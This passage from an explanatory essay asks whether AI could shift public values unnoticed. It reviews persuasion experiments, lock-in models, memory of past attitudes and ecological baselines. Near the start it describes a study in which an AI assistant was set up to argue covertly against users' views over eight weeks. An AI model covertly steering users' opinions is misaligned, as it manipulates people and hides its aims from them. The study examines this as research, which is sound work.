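Most of the effect then disappeared. The researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 gave their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised far more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

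The participants in these studies all discussed politics because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it for twelve weeks, the first four without any persuasion. During the last eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

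| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error on the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The assistant meant to argue covertly about basic income brought it up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

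Some people in the covert group never encountered the argument, but that explains only part of the difference. Assignment to the covert group raised the chance of encountering it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who were likely to hear the argument more often were no more persuaded.

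Timing also exaggerates the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as the conversation ended, while the covert remarks could be weeks old by the final survey. The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded quickly, so measuring the open conversation's effect later would probably have shown a smaller gap. Among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up basic income within a day of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though the researchers caution against treating that figure as causal.

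The change in a population's average is the laboratory effect multiplied by the share of people it reaches and the share of the effect that lasts. If one adult in 20 had a single conversation like those in the British experiments, with 1.9 points of the effect remaining after most of a year, the national average would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about a tenth of a point.

This reasoning may not carry over to values. A covert campaign depends on people bringing up the right subject, whereas the shift that Rahman and colleagues found came from ordinary help with a personal dilemma, which people can ask for every day. Whether daily use adds up depends on how much of each shift remains when the next conversation begins. If every conversation moves someone by 0.4 points and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains at the start of the next one, the total levels off at 0.4/(1 − *r*), which is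 0.4 points if nothing remains, 0.8 if half does, and 4 if nine-tenths does. The American experiment suggests that *r* is close to zero, but it tested only one conversation per person.

### A model of lock-in

Mathematical models can simulate people and AI systems over longer periods than any experiment has covered, provided their assumptions hold. Tomašev and colleagues built one to study lock-in, in which people stay attached to old values after conditions have changed. At each step, a person's values V move by α × (M − V) towards M, the assistant's picture of those values, and by *w* × (E − V) towards E, the values that conditions reward. The assistant also updates M by λ × (V − M). The simulations add a small random change, to represent people trying out new ideas, and a pull towards the average values of each person's social contacts. They include 1,000 people, each with their own assistant,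 while E either drifts or jumps, as it might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis.

A jump shows how lock-in works. Take one person and one value, and leave out the random changes and the social contacts. V, M and E all start at 0, and then E jumps to 1. Let *w* be 0.05 and λ be 0.1, the model's default values, and let the assistant have a strong influence, with α at 0.5. On the first step the person moves to 0.05. On the second, conditions pull her forward by 0.0475, but the assistant's picture of her is still at 0 and pulls her back by 0.025. She advances by less than half as much as she would have alone. The equations give the number of steps she needs to cover 90% of the distance:

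| Influence of the assistant (α) | Speed at which it learns (λ) | Steps to cover 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 286 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 0 | never: she stops at 9% |

In this simple version, lock-in is permanent only if the assistant stops learning. Otherwise the person eventually reaches E, although 286 steps may be too slow if E jumps again before then. In the full simulations, recovery times rose sharply once α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that weaken their pull and learn faster when a user is falling behind. A real assistant would need some way to detect this, since it can't observe E directly.

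Lock-in can also slow change in the conditions themselves. In an extended version of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so E moves partly towards the population's average. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, and λ is 0.1, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even when AI has no influence. The speed drops to a third when α is 0.1 and to a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

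The experiments measured a different kind of influence from the one in this model, so they neither confirm nor refute it. In the model, an assistant only pulls people back towards their own earlier values. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot pushed people away from their earlier judgements, and in the American study, three different chatbots moved people in the same new direction.

Two further simplifications limit what the model can show about shifting baselines. It assumes that people should follow every change in E, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions might come to reward the erosion of human rights. In that case, an assistant that held people back would protect them. The model also keeps the same population throughout, whereas Pauly's syndrome depends on newcomers replacing people who remember earlier conditions.

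### When everyone consults the same AI

Lock-in can also arise when people share one AI rather than each having a separate assistant. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a single AI that learns from all its users and passes on what it has learned. Each user has some evidence about an unknown quantity, consults the AI, and treats its answer as independent information. But the answer already contains the user's own earlier belief, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI then learns from her increased confidence, and the next round starts from these updated beliefs.

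The effect of this loop depends on how much the users and the AI trust each other. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, *b* the weight each user gives to the AI's, and *n* the number of users. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. At 1 or below, it finds the right one. With 100 users, if the two weights are equal, the threshold is *a* = *b* = 0.1, so the group goes wrong even if the users and the AI discount each other's beliefs by almost nine-tenths. Qiu and colleagues note that people probably give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

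The two models differ in how AI affects variety. In Tomašev's model, an assistant that learns only from its own user keeps her close to her past values, and the influence of social contacts makes groups alike. In Qiu's model, the shared AI makes everyone's views converge. Qiu's model also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people can miss. Where values have no correct answer, the loop could still make a population uniform and certain, but showing that it had settled on the wrong values would require a separate argument.

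Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as it should if newer models had learned from people influenced by older ones. When they followed individual heavy users instead, all six versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

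These results are about what people type. A user who asks about fewer moral topics may have found a more specific use for the chatbot, and her values may be as unusual as before. Rahman and colleagues measured values directly and found no sign that people's priorities were converging on the same ranking, even though the average moved towards personal focus. However, they studied a single session, which is a short time for convergence to develop.

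### What nobody has yet measured

None of this work directly measures a lasting change in a whole population's values and traces it to AI. The two experiments on values involved 253 people in total, and the longer follow-up lasted 16 days. In the experiments that ran for months, participants answered questions about policy or donations. WildChat covers a year and many thousands of people, but it records topics of conversation rather than values.

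The control groups in these studies also used AI or read text it had written, so the comparisons would miss any change in values that AI use in any form causes in both groups. In the Hong Kong study, the control group chatted with an AI about pets. Rahman's control group read AI-written text, Hackenburg's talked to ChatGPT, and Velez's used an AI assistant for the full eight weeks. This design was the right choice for isolating the effect of an argument or a live conversation.

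Detecting such a change would take a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions about their values every year. Some of them would have to use AI much less than others, for reasons unrelated to what they already valued. Researchers could arrange this by giving randomly chosen people free access to an assistant, or by paying them to go without one. Ideally, the panel would have started before its members used AI and would keep adding young people who have never known life without it.

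Even a panel like this could miss part of the effect. If AI changes one person's values and she then influences her friends, their values will change whether or not they use AI. Heavy and light users would look alike because the values of both groups had changed. Comparing whole towns or schools that adopted AI at different times would capture more of this influence, but it would require far more people, and other differences between the places would be more likely to affect the results.

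## How well people judge that values have changed

Even an ideal panel would show only whether values had changed, not whether people had noticed. Papworth's second condition requires comparing people's beliefs about the past with an independent record, which in the Yorkshire study was bird counts. For values, the closest equivalent is an old survey, and American pollsters have repeated some questions for half a century or more.

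### Remembering one's own opinions

*Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman. They asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether busing children to other schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in groups, where someone secretly working with the researchers argued against the group's original view. Many students changed their minds. When asked to recall their original answers, they showed personal amnesia, remembering opinions much closer to their new ones.

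*Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises Gregory Markus's (1986) study of American parents and their children, who gave their positions on subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982. In the second interview, they also recalled their 1973 positions. Their positions had been fairly stable, but they remembered them as even more stable.

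Party loyalty gives a sharper test because switching parties is a definite event. In a national panel that Lowenthal and Loewenstein also describe, about 22% of Americans changed the party they identified with between 1972 and 1976. Of those who changed, 91% said they had not, while 96% of those who kept the same party correctly said they had. These figures imply that only about 5% of the panel reported a change, and that roughly three in five of those people had not changed.

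Lowenthal and Loewenstein ran a shorter panel in which 163 registered voters in Pennsylvania rated two political issues and two presidential candidates from 0 to 100 in August and October 1996. About half of the ratings moved by 10 points or more. On welfare reform, 17% of the people whose rating had moved said that it had, but so did 20% of the people whose rating had not. Reported change was not significantly related to actual change on this topic or the other three.

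Some of this movement must be noise. A voter who says 60 in August and 70 in October may have picked a different number for the same opinion, in which case she would be right to say she hadn't changed her mind. Lowenthal and Loewenstein concede this, but they point out that 28% of ratings moved by at least 20 points.

The psychologist Michael Ross argued that people usually infer their old opinions instead of retrieving them. They start from what they think now and adjust it according to a theory of how people change. They usually assume that opinions stay the same, which produces amnesia. A different theory can make them overestimate change. Many people believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, so older people remember having been more progressive than they were. The parents in Markus's study thought their views had changed more than their children thought their own had, although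 the two groups did not differ significantly.

These theories also vary by subject. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compared laypeople's estimates with long-term data and reported that laypeople underestimated cumulative change in all five main personality traits, but in only 36% of the measures of self and identity. A finding about party loyalty may therefore not hold for a value such as honesty.

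### Why memories cannot replace a survey

Researchers could ask people to remember what they valued before chatbots. Smith (1982), in *Recalling Attitudes*, tested this approach with the General Social Survey, a large American survey that began in 1972. Interviewers asked people what they thought about three subjects, and then what they had thought ten years earlier. Smith weighted the recalled opinions by year of birth to match the adult population of the early 1970s, and compared them with the survey's results from that time.

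Most people projected their present opinions onto the past. On laws against interracial marriage, 93% gave the same answer for their views in 1982 and their remembered views in 1972. Yet when the survey had asked the same people this question twice, about four to six weeks apart, only 86% had answered consistently.

The few who did report a change mostly remembered a more traditional past, and this was enough to distort the total:

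| White Americans who favoured laws against interracial marriage | Share |
|---|---|
| Survey in 1972 | 39.3% |
| The same generations, surveyed in 1982 | 40.5% |
| The same generations in 1982, recalling 1972 | 47.0% |
| All adults in 1982 | 32.9% |

Support had fallen by about 6 points in the population, but people's recollections implied a fall of 14. People also remembered changing their minds, though hardly anyone had. Support fell because younger adults were replacing older ones.

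On communism, even the recalled direction of change was wrong. Recall overstated by 26.5 points the share of people who had considered communism the worst form of government. Hostility to communism had eased in the early 1970s as relations with the Soviet Union improved, and Smith suspected that people were thinking of the anti-communist 1950s. Recall matched the old survey only on school busing, where opinion had barely changed.

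Smith also calculated that people's opinions in 1982 would have given a better estimate of opinion in the early 1970s than their memories did. Asking people what they used to value can therefore be less accurate than assuming their values never changed.

### Guessing what other people used to think

People might lose track of their own opinions and still know how society has changed. Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana (2022) tested this, in a study Mastroianni describes in *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* on his blog, Experimental History. They asked 150 Americans to name subjects on which public opinion had changed over the past 50 years, and found 51 questions on those subjects that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. A nationally representative sample of 943 people then estimated how the public had answered 20 of these questions each, in the earliest and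 latest years on record.

The average guess was about right on two questions. It overstated the change on 57% of the questions, understated it on 20% and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, people correctly thought that more Americans would vote for a woman as president than in 1978, but greatly exaggerated the increase. Support for banning handguns had fallen since 1987, but people thought it had risen.

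Older and younger people were equally biased, however far back the question went, so having lived through a period didn't help people describe its opinions. If older people had been more accurate, that would have been a sign of generational amnesia. Mastroianni and Dana think everyone relied on the same stereotype of a very conservative past and a much more liberal present. A second study supported this explanation by finding that people overestimated the liberal shift most on the questions they considered most political.

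Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) replied in *The accuracy of gist* that people would need a pollster's precision to pass this test. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data and two other American datasets, covering 2,236 people in all. In each dataset, the average perceived change correlated at about 0.7 with the actual change. Among people who thought an opinion had changed, 70% got the direction right.

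Both papers can be correct, because uniform exaggeration doesn't affect a correlation. If three opinions moved by 5, 10 and 15 points and people guessed 10, 20 and 30, the correlation would be perfect even though every guess was double the actual change. The 70% figure leaves out everyone who guessed that nothing had changed, and a coin toss would get 50%. The reanalysis still shows that people have a rough idea of which opinions have changed most.

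Two of the exceptions that Vartanova and colleagues found are relevant to AI. People tended to underestimate the fastest changes, such as the growing acceptance of gay marriage, so a sudden shift in values might look smaller than it was. People also seemed to infer some changes from events, assuming for example that so many mass shootings must have increased support for gun control. They might likewise assume that a technology as prominent as AI must have changed what people value.

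A wrong belief about the past can also change how people judge the present. In another experiment, Mastroianni and Dana asked people to imagine that 50% of Americans supported a ban on the death penalty. Participants thought Congress would be more justified in passing the ban if support had risen from 33% than if it had fallen from 67%, even though current support was the same in both cases.

### The illusion of moral decline

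In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) studied beliefs about how kindly and honestly people treat each other. They collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined, and people were no more likely to say so in recent surveys than in old ones. Surveys from 59 other countries gave similar results.

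If all these people had been right, reports of current behaviour would have grown steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this using 4.5 million Americans' answers to 107 other survey questions, asked between 1965 and 2020. Pollsters had asked, for instance, whether people had been treated with respect the day before, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

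That statistic can be very small even when the change is worth knowing about. If the share of people who consider others helpful fell steadily from 55% to 45% over the whole period, the year would explain only about 0.3% of the variation between individual answers. But a ten-point fall is about a fifth of a standard deviation, while participants in one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys perceived a decline of about one standard deviation since they were born. Even if a ten-point fall did occur, people exaggerate it several times over.

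Shifting baselines could also keep people's answers the same while behaviour changed. Drivers in Los Angeles might have described the traffic as "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although it had become much worse. Similarly, people might describe their neighbours as honest by the standards of the day. Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipated this objection and replied that most of their questions concerned specific acts, such as being mugged. This is a good answer for behaviour, but it would be harder to give for values, because questions about them often depend on words such as "fair" and "important".

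In a further study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at five points in time:

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| The year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| The year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants, whatever their age, thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Like the fisheries scientists in Pauly's essay, they used the start of their own experience as a baseline. But the scientists missed a loss because they took a depleted sea as normal, whereas the participants compared the present with an idealised past and saw a loss that is not in the record.

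Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce the illusion. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. This would explain why people saw no decline before their birth, a period they can't remember. It also fits the finding that participants thought people they knew personally had become better over 15 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert do not claim to have shown that this mechanism causes the illusion.

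### Why the pattern differs from ecology

Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with ecology. Most ecological studies compare older and younger people without a historical record to check them against. In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys, older people perceived more moral decline since their birth than younger people did, by about 0.8 points for a 40-year difference in age. Old and young perceived the same decline per year, and the older people's total was larger because it covered more years. A researcher who had only the totals might wrongly conclude that the young had forgotten how good people used to be.

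People are probably also more likely to misjudge changes in morals than changes in a fishery. A fisher describes waters he has worked in himself, while someone judging a country's morals is describing millions of strangers, whom she knows mainly from the news and from stories about the past. She can more easily imagine a change that didn't happen, and is less likely to discover her mistake.

Majorities have reported moral decline for seventy years, so they will probably report it in the 2030s whether or not AI has changed anything. If most people then say that AI has made society less honest, their answers will be weak evidence that it has.

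### How standards follow behaviour

People's moral categories can also expand or shrink without their noticing. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked them to identify the blue ones. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to count some purple dots as blue. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of professionals who check identity documents, notes that Levari's team reported a similar effect for threatening faces. The team also asked people to approve or reject research proposals on ethical grounds. As unethical proposals became rarer, people started to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved before.

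This effect, which Levari and colleagues named prevalence-induced concept change, can conceal an improvement. A school might record 40 cases of bullying a year, all of them violent. Twenty years later there are only 10 violent cases, but teachers now also count 30 cases of cruel remarks as bullying. The total is still 40, so anyone who reads only the totals will think nothing has improved.

Follow-up studies have given mixed results. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large group of online participants looked for disease in images of skin lesions. When diseased lesions were rare and participants learned after each answer whether they were right, they grew more reluctant to report disease, the opposite of Levari's result. Without feedback the reluctance disappeared, but the shift in Levari's direction was weak and not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence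 and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) also describes two opposite effects of rarity, and cites evidence that feedback can determine which one appears.

People aren't told after each moral judgement whether it was correct, so moral categories seem more likely to shift as Levari found. But the skin study suggests the effect may be small outside the original tasks, and these follow-ups tested perception rather than ethics.

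A second mechanism depends on what people see others doing. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that people consider a behaviour more moral when it is common than when it is rare, whether the behaviour is selfish or generous. In a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2017), Lindström suggested that the heuristic could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

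*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people. Participants judged a behaviour, learned that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and judged it again. They rated it as more moral after learning it was common and less moral after learning it was rare, and the increase was larger than the decrease. The effect was weaker for harmful acts than for questions of fairness or convention, and weaker for participants' own moral views than for their beliefs about what others considered moral. Learning that a practice is common may therefore change people's beliefs about public values more than it changes their own values.

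The association also appears outside experiments. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. Those who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justified. A survey can't establish which belief came first, and people who approve of something may assume others do it too.

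Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people also mix up what is common and what is approved when they recall information. Someone who remembers that smoking was common in the 1960s, for example, may conclude that most people approved of it.

Both mechanisms make people's standards change with behaviour. People judge borderline cases more strictly as a wrong becomes rare, and judge the wrong itself more leniently as it becomes common. AI could therefore change values without persuading anyone. If most people sent condolence letters written by a chatbot, the practice would probably start to seem acceptable, even to people who had never used a chatbot. Experiments on conversations with chatbots would miss this effect.

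### Where values fall in Papworth's table

The studies with a record to check against fall into different parts of Papworth's table:

| What people judged | What the record shows | What people believed | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own party, 1972–1976 | About 22% changed | Most of those who changed said they hadn't | Personal amnesia |
| Their own view of interracial marriage laws, 1972–1982 | Almost no change within generations | More of them used to favour the laws | Memory illusion |
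| Other people's kindness and honesty | Little or no change | A marked decline | Memory illusion |
| Public opinion on 51 questions | Mostly real changes | Larger changes, usually in the right direction | None |

The last row has no category because Papworth's table covers only whether people noticed a change, not whether they exaggerated it. Exaggeration seems to be the most common error in judging how public opinion has changed.

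Generational amnesia, the form closest to Pauly's original idea, has the least support here, but Mastroianni and Dana's method could hardly have detected it. They chose subjects on which people already believed opinion had changed, which excluded any value that had shifted without anyone noticing. Pollsters also tend to miss such shifts, because they have little reason to keep asking about something nobody disputes.

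Mastroianni and Dana's participants exaggerated how conservative people used to be. They also slightly underestimated how liberal people are now, which is a slight hint of change blindness.

### What researchers need to record now

People can't reliably remember their past values, so a study of the AI era needs to record their answers before they change. Suppose a woman rates the acceptability of sending an AI-written condolence letter as 2 out of 7 in 2027 and 6 in 2037. If she then recalls her first rating as a 6, she has personal amnesia. If she recalls it as a 2, she has noticed the change. If 20-year-olds in 2037 assume that people have always accepted such letters, and older people know they haven't, that is generational amnesia. Without the 2027 answers, researchers couldn't distinguish any of these from a memory illusion.

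Besides her own rating, researchers need her estimate of how other people would answer in 2027, because if she later misjudges public values, she might have made the same error at the start. They should also ask how common she thinks the practice is, to see whether approval follows perceived frequency. They should repeat some of the questions after a few weeks to learn how much her answers vary when her opinion has not changed.

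The survey should include a fixed set of borderline cases to detect whether categories are expanding or shrinking. A question such as "Is it wrong to deceive people?" could get the same answers for decades while people's idea of deception changed. If participants instead judge the same ten descriptions of behaviour each time, researchers can see which ones they count as deception. Some questions should cover values that nobody currently expects to change, since those are the most likely to shift unnoticed.

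The study would also have to run for a long time. Lowenthal and Loewenstein found that people with extreme ratings were the least likely to change them over two months. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions* (2023) followed people in the United States and the Netherlands for up to 13 years and found that those with extreme views tended to become more moderate. Researchers who stopped after a few months could wrongly classify people as stable when their views would later change.

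## Choosing a kind of reference state

Surveys that start now can record what people value in the late 2020s, but someone must still decide whether those answers are the right standard for judging later ones. A reference state is a baseline chosen deliberately, by a stated method, as the standard for judging a system's present condition. Ecologists have several methods of choosing one, and the same river or forest can look healthy by one method and damaged by another.

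*Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* combines results from streams where engineers had repaired the channel and the flow of water. Measures of which organisms lived there were consistently better in restored streams than in degraded ones. Photosynthesis was higher in degraded streams than in reference streams, and it tended to stay high after restoration, although the difference between restored and reference streams was not statistically significant. Someone who compared restored streams only with degraded ones would not know that a fall in photosynthesis was a sign of recovery.

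### Four reference conditions for streams

In *Setting expectations for the ecological condition of streams* (2006), John Stoddard and colleagues distinguished four of the things ecologists meant by "reference condition."

Historical condition is the state of a stream at a chosen time in the past. To describe it, ecologists need old surveys, maps, museum specimens or remains in the sediment. Its great advantage is that nothing anyone does to the stream today can lower the standard. But old records are patchy, and the result depends on the date chosen, since a stream before factories was different from the same stream before farming. For public values, the counterpart is a survey from before chatbots came into wide use, such as the General Social Survey of 2021, whose answers AI can't alter. However, a comparison between 2021 and 2031 would also reflect everything else that happened in between,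 and the pandemic made 2021 an odd year to start from.

Minimally disturbed condition is the state of streams that people have hardly touched. Ecologists can measure such streams directly and, if they sample enough of them, learn how much healthy streams differ from one another. But these streams are hard to find, and they tend to be in steep, cold or remote places, so they are a poor guide to a lowland river that runs through farms. A researcher studying values could look for communities with almost no exposure to AI, such as a religious group that refuses most new technology. But its members refuse the technology because of values that already set them apart from other people long before chatbots existed.

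The least disturbed condition is the state of the best streams a region has left. Ecologists rank sites by some measure of disturbance, such as the amount of farmland upstream, and use the least disturbed as the reference. This is easy and always possible, but the standard falls as the region deteriorates. Suppose the best streams in a region score 80 out of 100 in 2000 and 65 in 2025, while an ordinary stream falls from 60 to 50. The ordinary stream has got worse, but its score relative to the reference has risen from 75% to 77%. The lightest users of AI in today's population would be a similar reference group. Any survey could identify them, but as AI spreads, the lightest users of one decade may use it as much as the heaviest users of the decade before.

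Best attainable condition is the condition the least disturbed streams would reach if managers used the best available practices for some years. Managers can achieve it, and it can be better than anything the region has now. To estimate it, ecologists have to predict how streams respond to good management, and the estimate changes with technology, land use and budgets. One counterpart is the values people would hold after thinking under good conditions, for instance in a citizens' assembly, where randomly chosen members hear evidence and debate it before they vote. The organisers decide what good conditions are, including which evidence and experts the members hear, so their own values can affect the result.

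Even where nearly every stream is degraded, ecologists can estimate an undisturbed state by comparing streams with different levels of disturbance. Kilgour and Stanfield (2006) did this for the Canadian part of the Lake Ontario region. They related stream condition to the share of surrounding land covered by hard surfaces, such as roads and roofs. They then used that relationship to "hindcast" the condition expected with less development, and treated the difference between the hindcast and present conditions as the damage.

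Suppose streams score 50 where hard surfaces cover 20% of the land and 65 where they cover 10%. A straight line through these points gives a score of 80 with no hard surfaces. But if the first few roads do most of the harm, the true score could be 95. Kilgour and Stanfield warn that their models can't predict conditions outside the range of the data. A researcher who plots people's values against their hours of AI use and extends the line to zero runs the same risk, because the line would miss any change that comes with a person's first few conversations.

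### What the site would be like today

The Society for Ecological Restoration, an American conservation organisation, publishes international standards for repairing ecosystems. In the 2019 edition, the target for a restored site is a reference model, an estimate of the condition the site would be in now if nobody had degraded it. That condition may differ from any the site was ever in, because ecosystems change on their own and the climate has changed too. If farmers drained a marsh in 1950, the reference model is the marsh as it would be today, after decades of warming, if they had not drained it.

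*International principles and standards for the practice of ecological restoration* (Gann, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) substantially revises the earlier version but keeps key elements of it. The botanic gardens network BGCI confirms that reference models still guide restoration in the new edition.

*Large‐scale experimental evaluation of woody plant removal in desert grassland* shows one way researchers build such a standard. Before the project began in 2005, they consulted a model that US federal agencies use to assess rangeland, which describes the states a type of land can be in and what causes it to change between them. In the model's reference state, the land had plenty of perennial grass and few shrubs. A pair of historical photographs taken at a known spot in the region supported that description. The researchers then found 17 sites that still looked like this and measured their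 vegetation. The measurements gave them target figures and showed how much those figures varied from site to site.

Each of these sources makes up for a weakness in another. A photograph can show that grass once grew in one spot, but it can't provide an average for a region. Modern sites can provide that average, but they may have lost species that nobody remembers, and researchers may then mistake a damaged site for an intact one. The 2019 standards warn of this mistake and name shifting baselines as the cause.

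The society also keeps the standard separate from the goal of a particular project. Restorers rate a site from one to five stars on features such as its species, its physical conditions and its connections to the surrounding landscape. The third edition also defines zero stars. Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026) explains that the stars do not grade the project and that not every site can reach five. A team can therefore aim for three stars without claiming that a three-star site is intact. Similarly, a developer could decide that an effect of AI on people's values is impractical to reverse, and still record it.

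For public values, the equivalent question is what people would value today if AI systems had never come into use. This is closer to what researchers want to know than a comparison with 2021, because it excludes changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose 40% of adults agreed with a statement in 2010, 50% in 2020, and 62% in 2025. Agreement rose 12 points after 2020, but if the earlier trend would have brought it to 55% by 2025, only the remaining 7 points need another explanation.

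The 55% estimate is also the weak point, because nobody can observe a 2025 without AI and opinion trends often stall or reverse. A researcher who expects AI to have had no effect can usually find a trend that would have led to 62% anyway, just as a land manager can blame the climate for damage done by overgrazing. Publishing forecasts in advance, along with the method and margin of error, would help.

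### A band instead of a point

Even an untouched river varies from year to year. Lisle emphasises that floods, volcanic eruptions and wildfires disturb all ecosystems, so each is at some stage of change after a major event. A reference year might fall just after a flood or after decades of calm. Lisle takes from Landres and colleagues (1999) the concept of the historical range of variability, which uses the spread of conditions over a period instead of a single figure. In North America, the concept applies particularly to the time before and after European settlement.

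To measure the range, ecologists need a long series of observations or many sites at different stages of recovery. Researchers studying values would need a question that pollsters have asked many times. Suppose nine surveys between 1980 and 2020 found that between 41% and 53% of parents considered obedience an important quality in a child. A result of 51% in 2030 would not be unusual, even if the 2020 figure had been 43%, but a result of 60% would be outside the range.

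A result outside the range may still be due to chance. If the answers vary at random around a steady level, the probability that the next result will be higher or lower than all *n* earlier ones is 2/(*n* + 1). That probability is 20% with nine earlier surveys and 5% with 39. Few questions about values have appeared in that many surveys.

The band can also hide a real change. If the share of parents who valued obedience had climbed steadily from 41% to 53% over forty years, a sudden drop to 42% would undo nearly all of the increase but stay within the band. The choice of period matters too, because a long period that includes wars and depressions produces a band so wide that almost nothing AI did to people's values would fall outside it. Researchers can reduce both problems by setting a band for the speed of change as well as for the level, and by fixing the period before they see the new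 results.

### Scoring a species against 1750

The Green Status of Species applies a historical reference state to individual species. Its publisher, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, is also responsible for the Red List of threatened species. IUCN (2021) instructs assessors to map the places where a species used to live, by default as of 1750, and to divide that range into spatial units. They then give each unit a weight according to the state of the species there today:

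- 0 if the species is absent;
- 3 if it is present but still at risk of disappearing from the unit;
- 6 if it is viable, with a low risk of disappearing;
- 9 if it is functional, meaning that it also plays its usual part in the ecosystem.

With *N* units, the Green Score is the sum of the weights divided by 9 × *N*, as a percentage. For example, an otter species that lived in six river basins in 1750 might now be absent from two, present in two, viable in one and functional in one. Its weights would add up to 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 21 out of a possible 54, so its score would be 39%. IUCN calls a species with a score above 20% but no higher than 50% "largely depleted".

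Suppose the otter had already disappeared from the two empty basins by 1950. Assessors who used the range in that year would count only four basins, and the score would be 21/36, or 58%. The species would move up to "moderately depleted" even though the number of otters had not increased. To avoid shifting baselines, IUCN asks for a date "as early as feasible", but accepts that records become scarcer the further back assessors go. It allows dates from 1500 to 1950, and says that species in the same region under similar threats should have similar dates.

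How assessors divide the range also affects the result. If they treated the two empty basins as one unit, the otter would score 21/45, or 47%. IUCN therefore wants units of similar importance to the species, and doesn't allow assessors to draw boundaries around fragments that human activity has recently created.

A second calculation compares the otter's present status with what it would have been without past conservation work. Suppose the otter would then be absent from one of the basins where it is now present, and present but not viable in the basin where it is now viable. The weights would add up to 15 and the score would be 28%. The IUCN calls the 11-point difference from the actual score the Conservation Legacy. The otter is still 61 points short of full recovery. In a study of values, that shortfall would correspond to the distance between today's answers and those of 2021, and the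 Conservation Legacy to the part of that distance that AI caused.

With a historical standard, people can still see a species' long absence while it is recovering. Durrell's *IUCN’s new Green Status of Species measures impact of conservation action* reports preliminary assessments of 181 species, including the grey wolf, which is on a promising path but remains far from its historical baseline.

A similar score for a value such as privacy could use communities or age groups as its units. Researchers might ask whether anyone in a group still holds the value, whether enough people hold it for it to last, and whether they act on it, such as by refusing to hand over personal data. A national average of 50% could mean that half of every group cares about privacy, or that no one in half the groups does. But such a score would count a return to the old state as recovery. That is usually reasonable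 for otters, but the values of 1750 included support for slavery, so deciding whether a high score is good would require a separate moral judgement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1991* (2024), often called the Nature Restoration Law, depends less on a baseline date. According to European Sources Online (2024), its overall target requires member states together to take restoration measures on at least 20% of land and 20% of sea by 2030, and in all ecosystems that need restoration by 2050. These percentages measure the area under restoration, not how much nature each place used to have.

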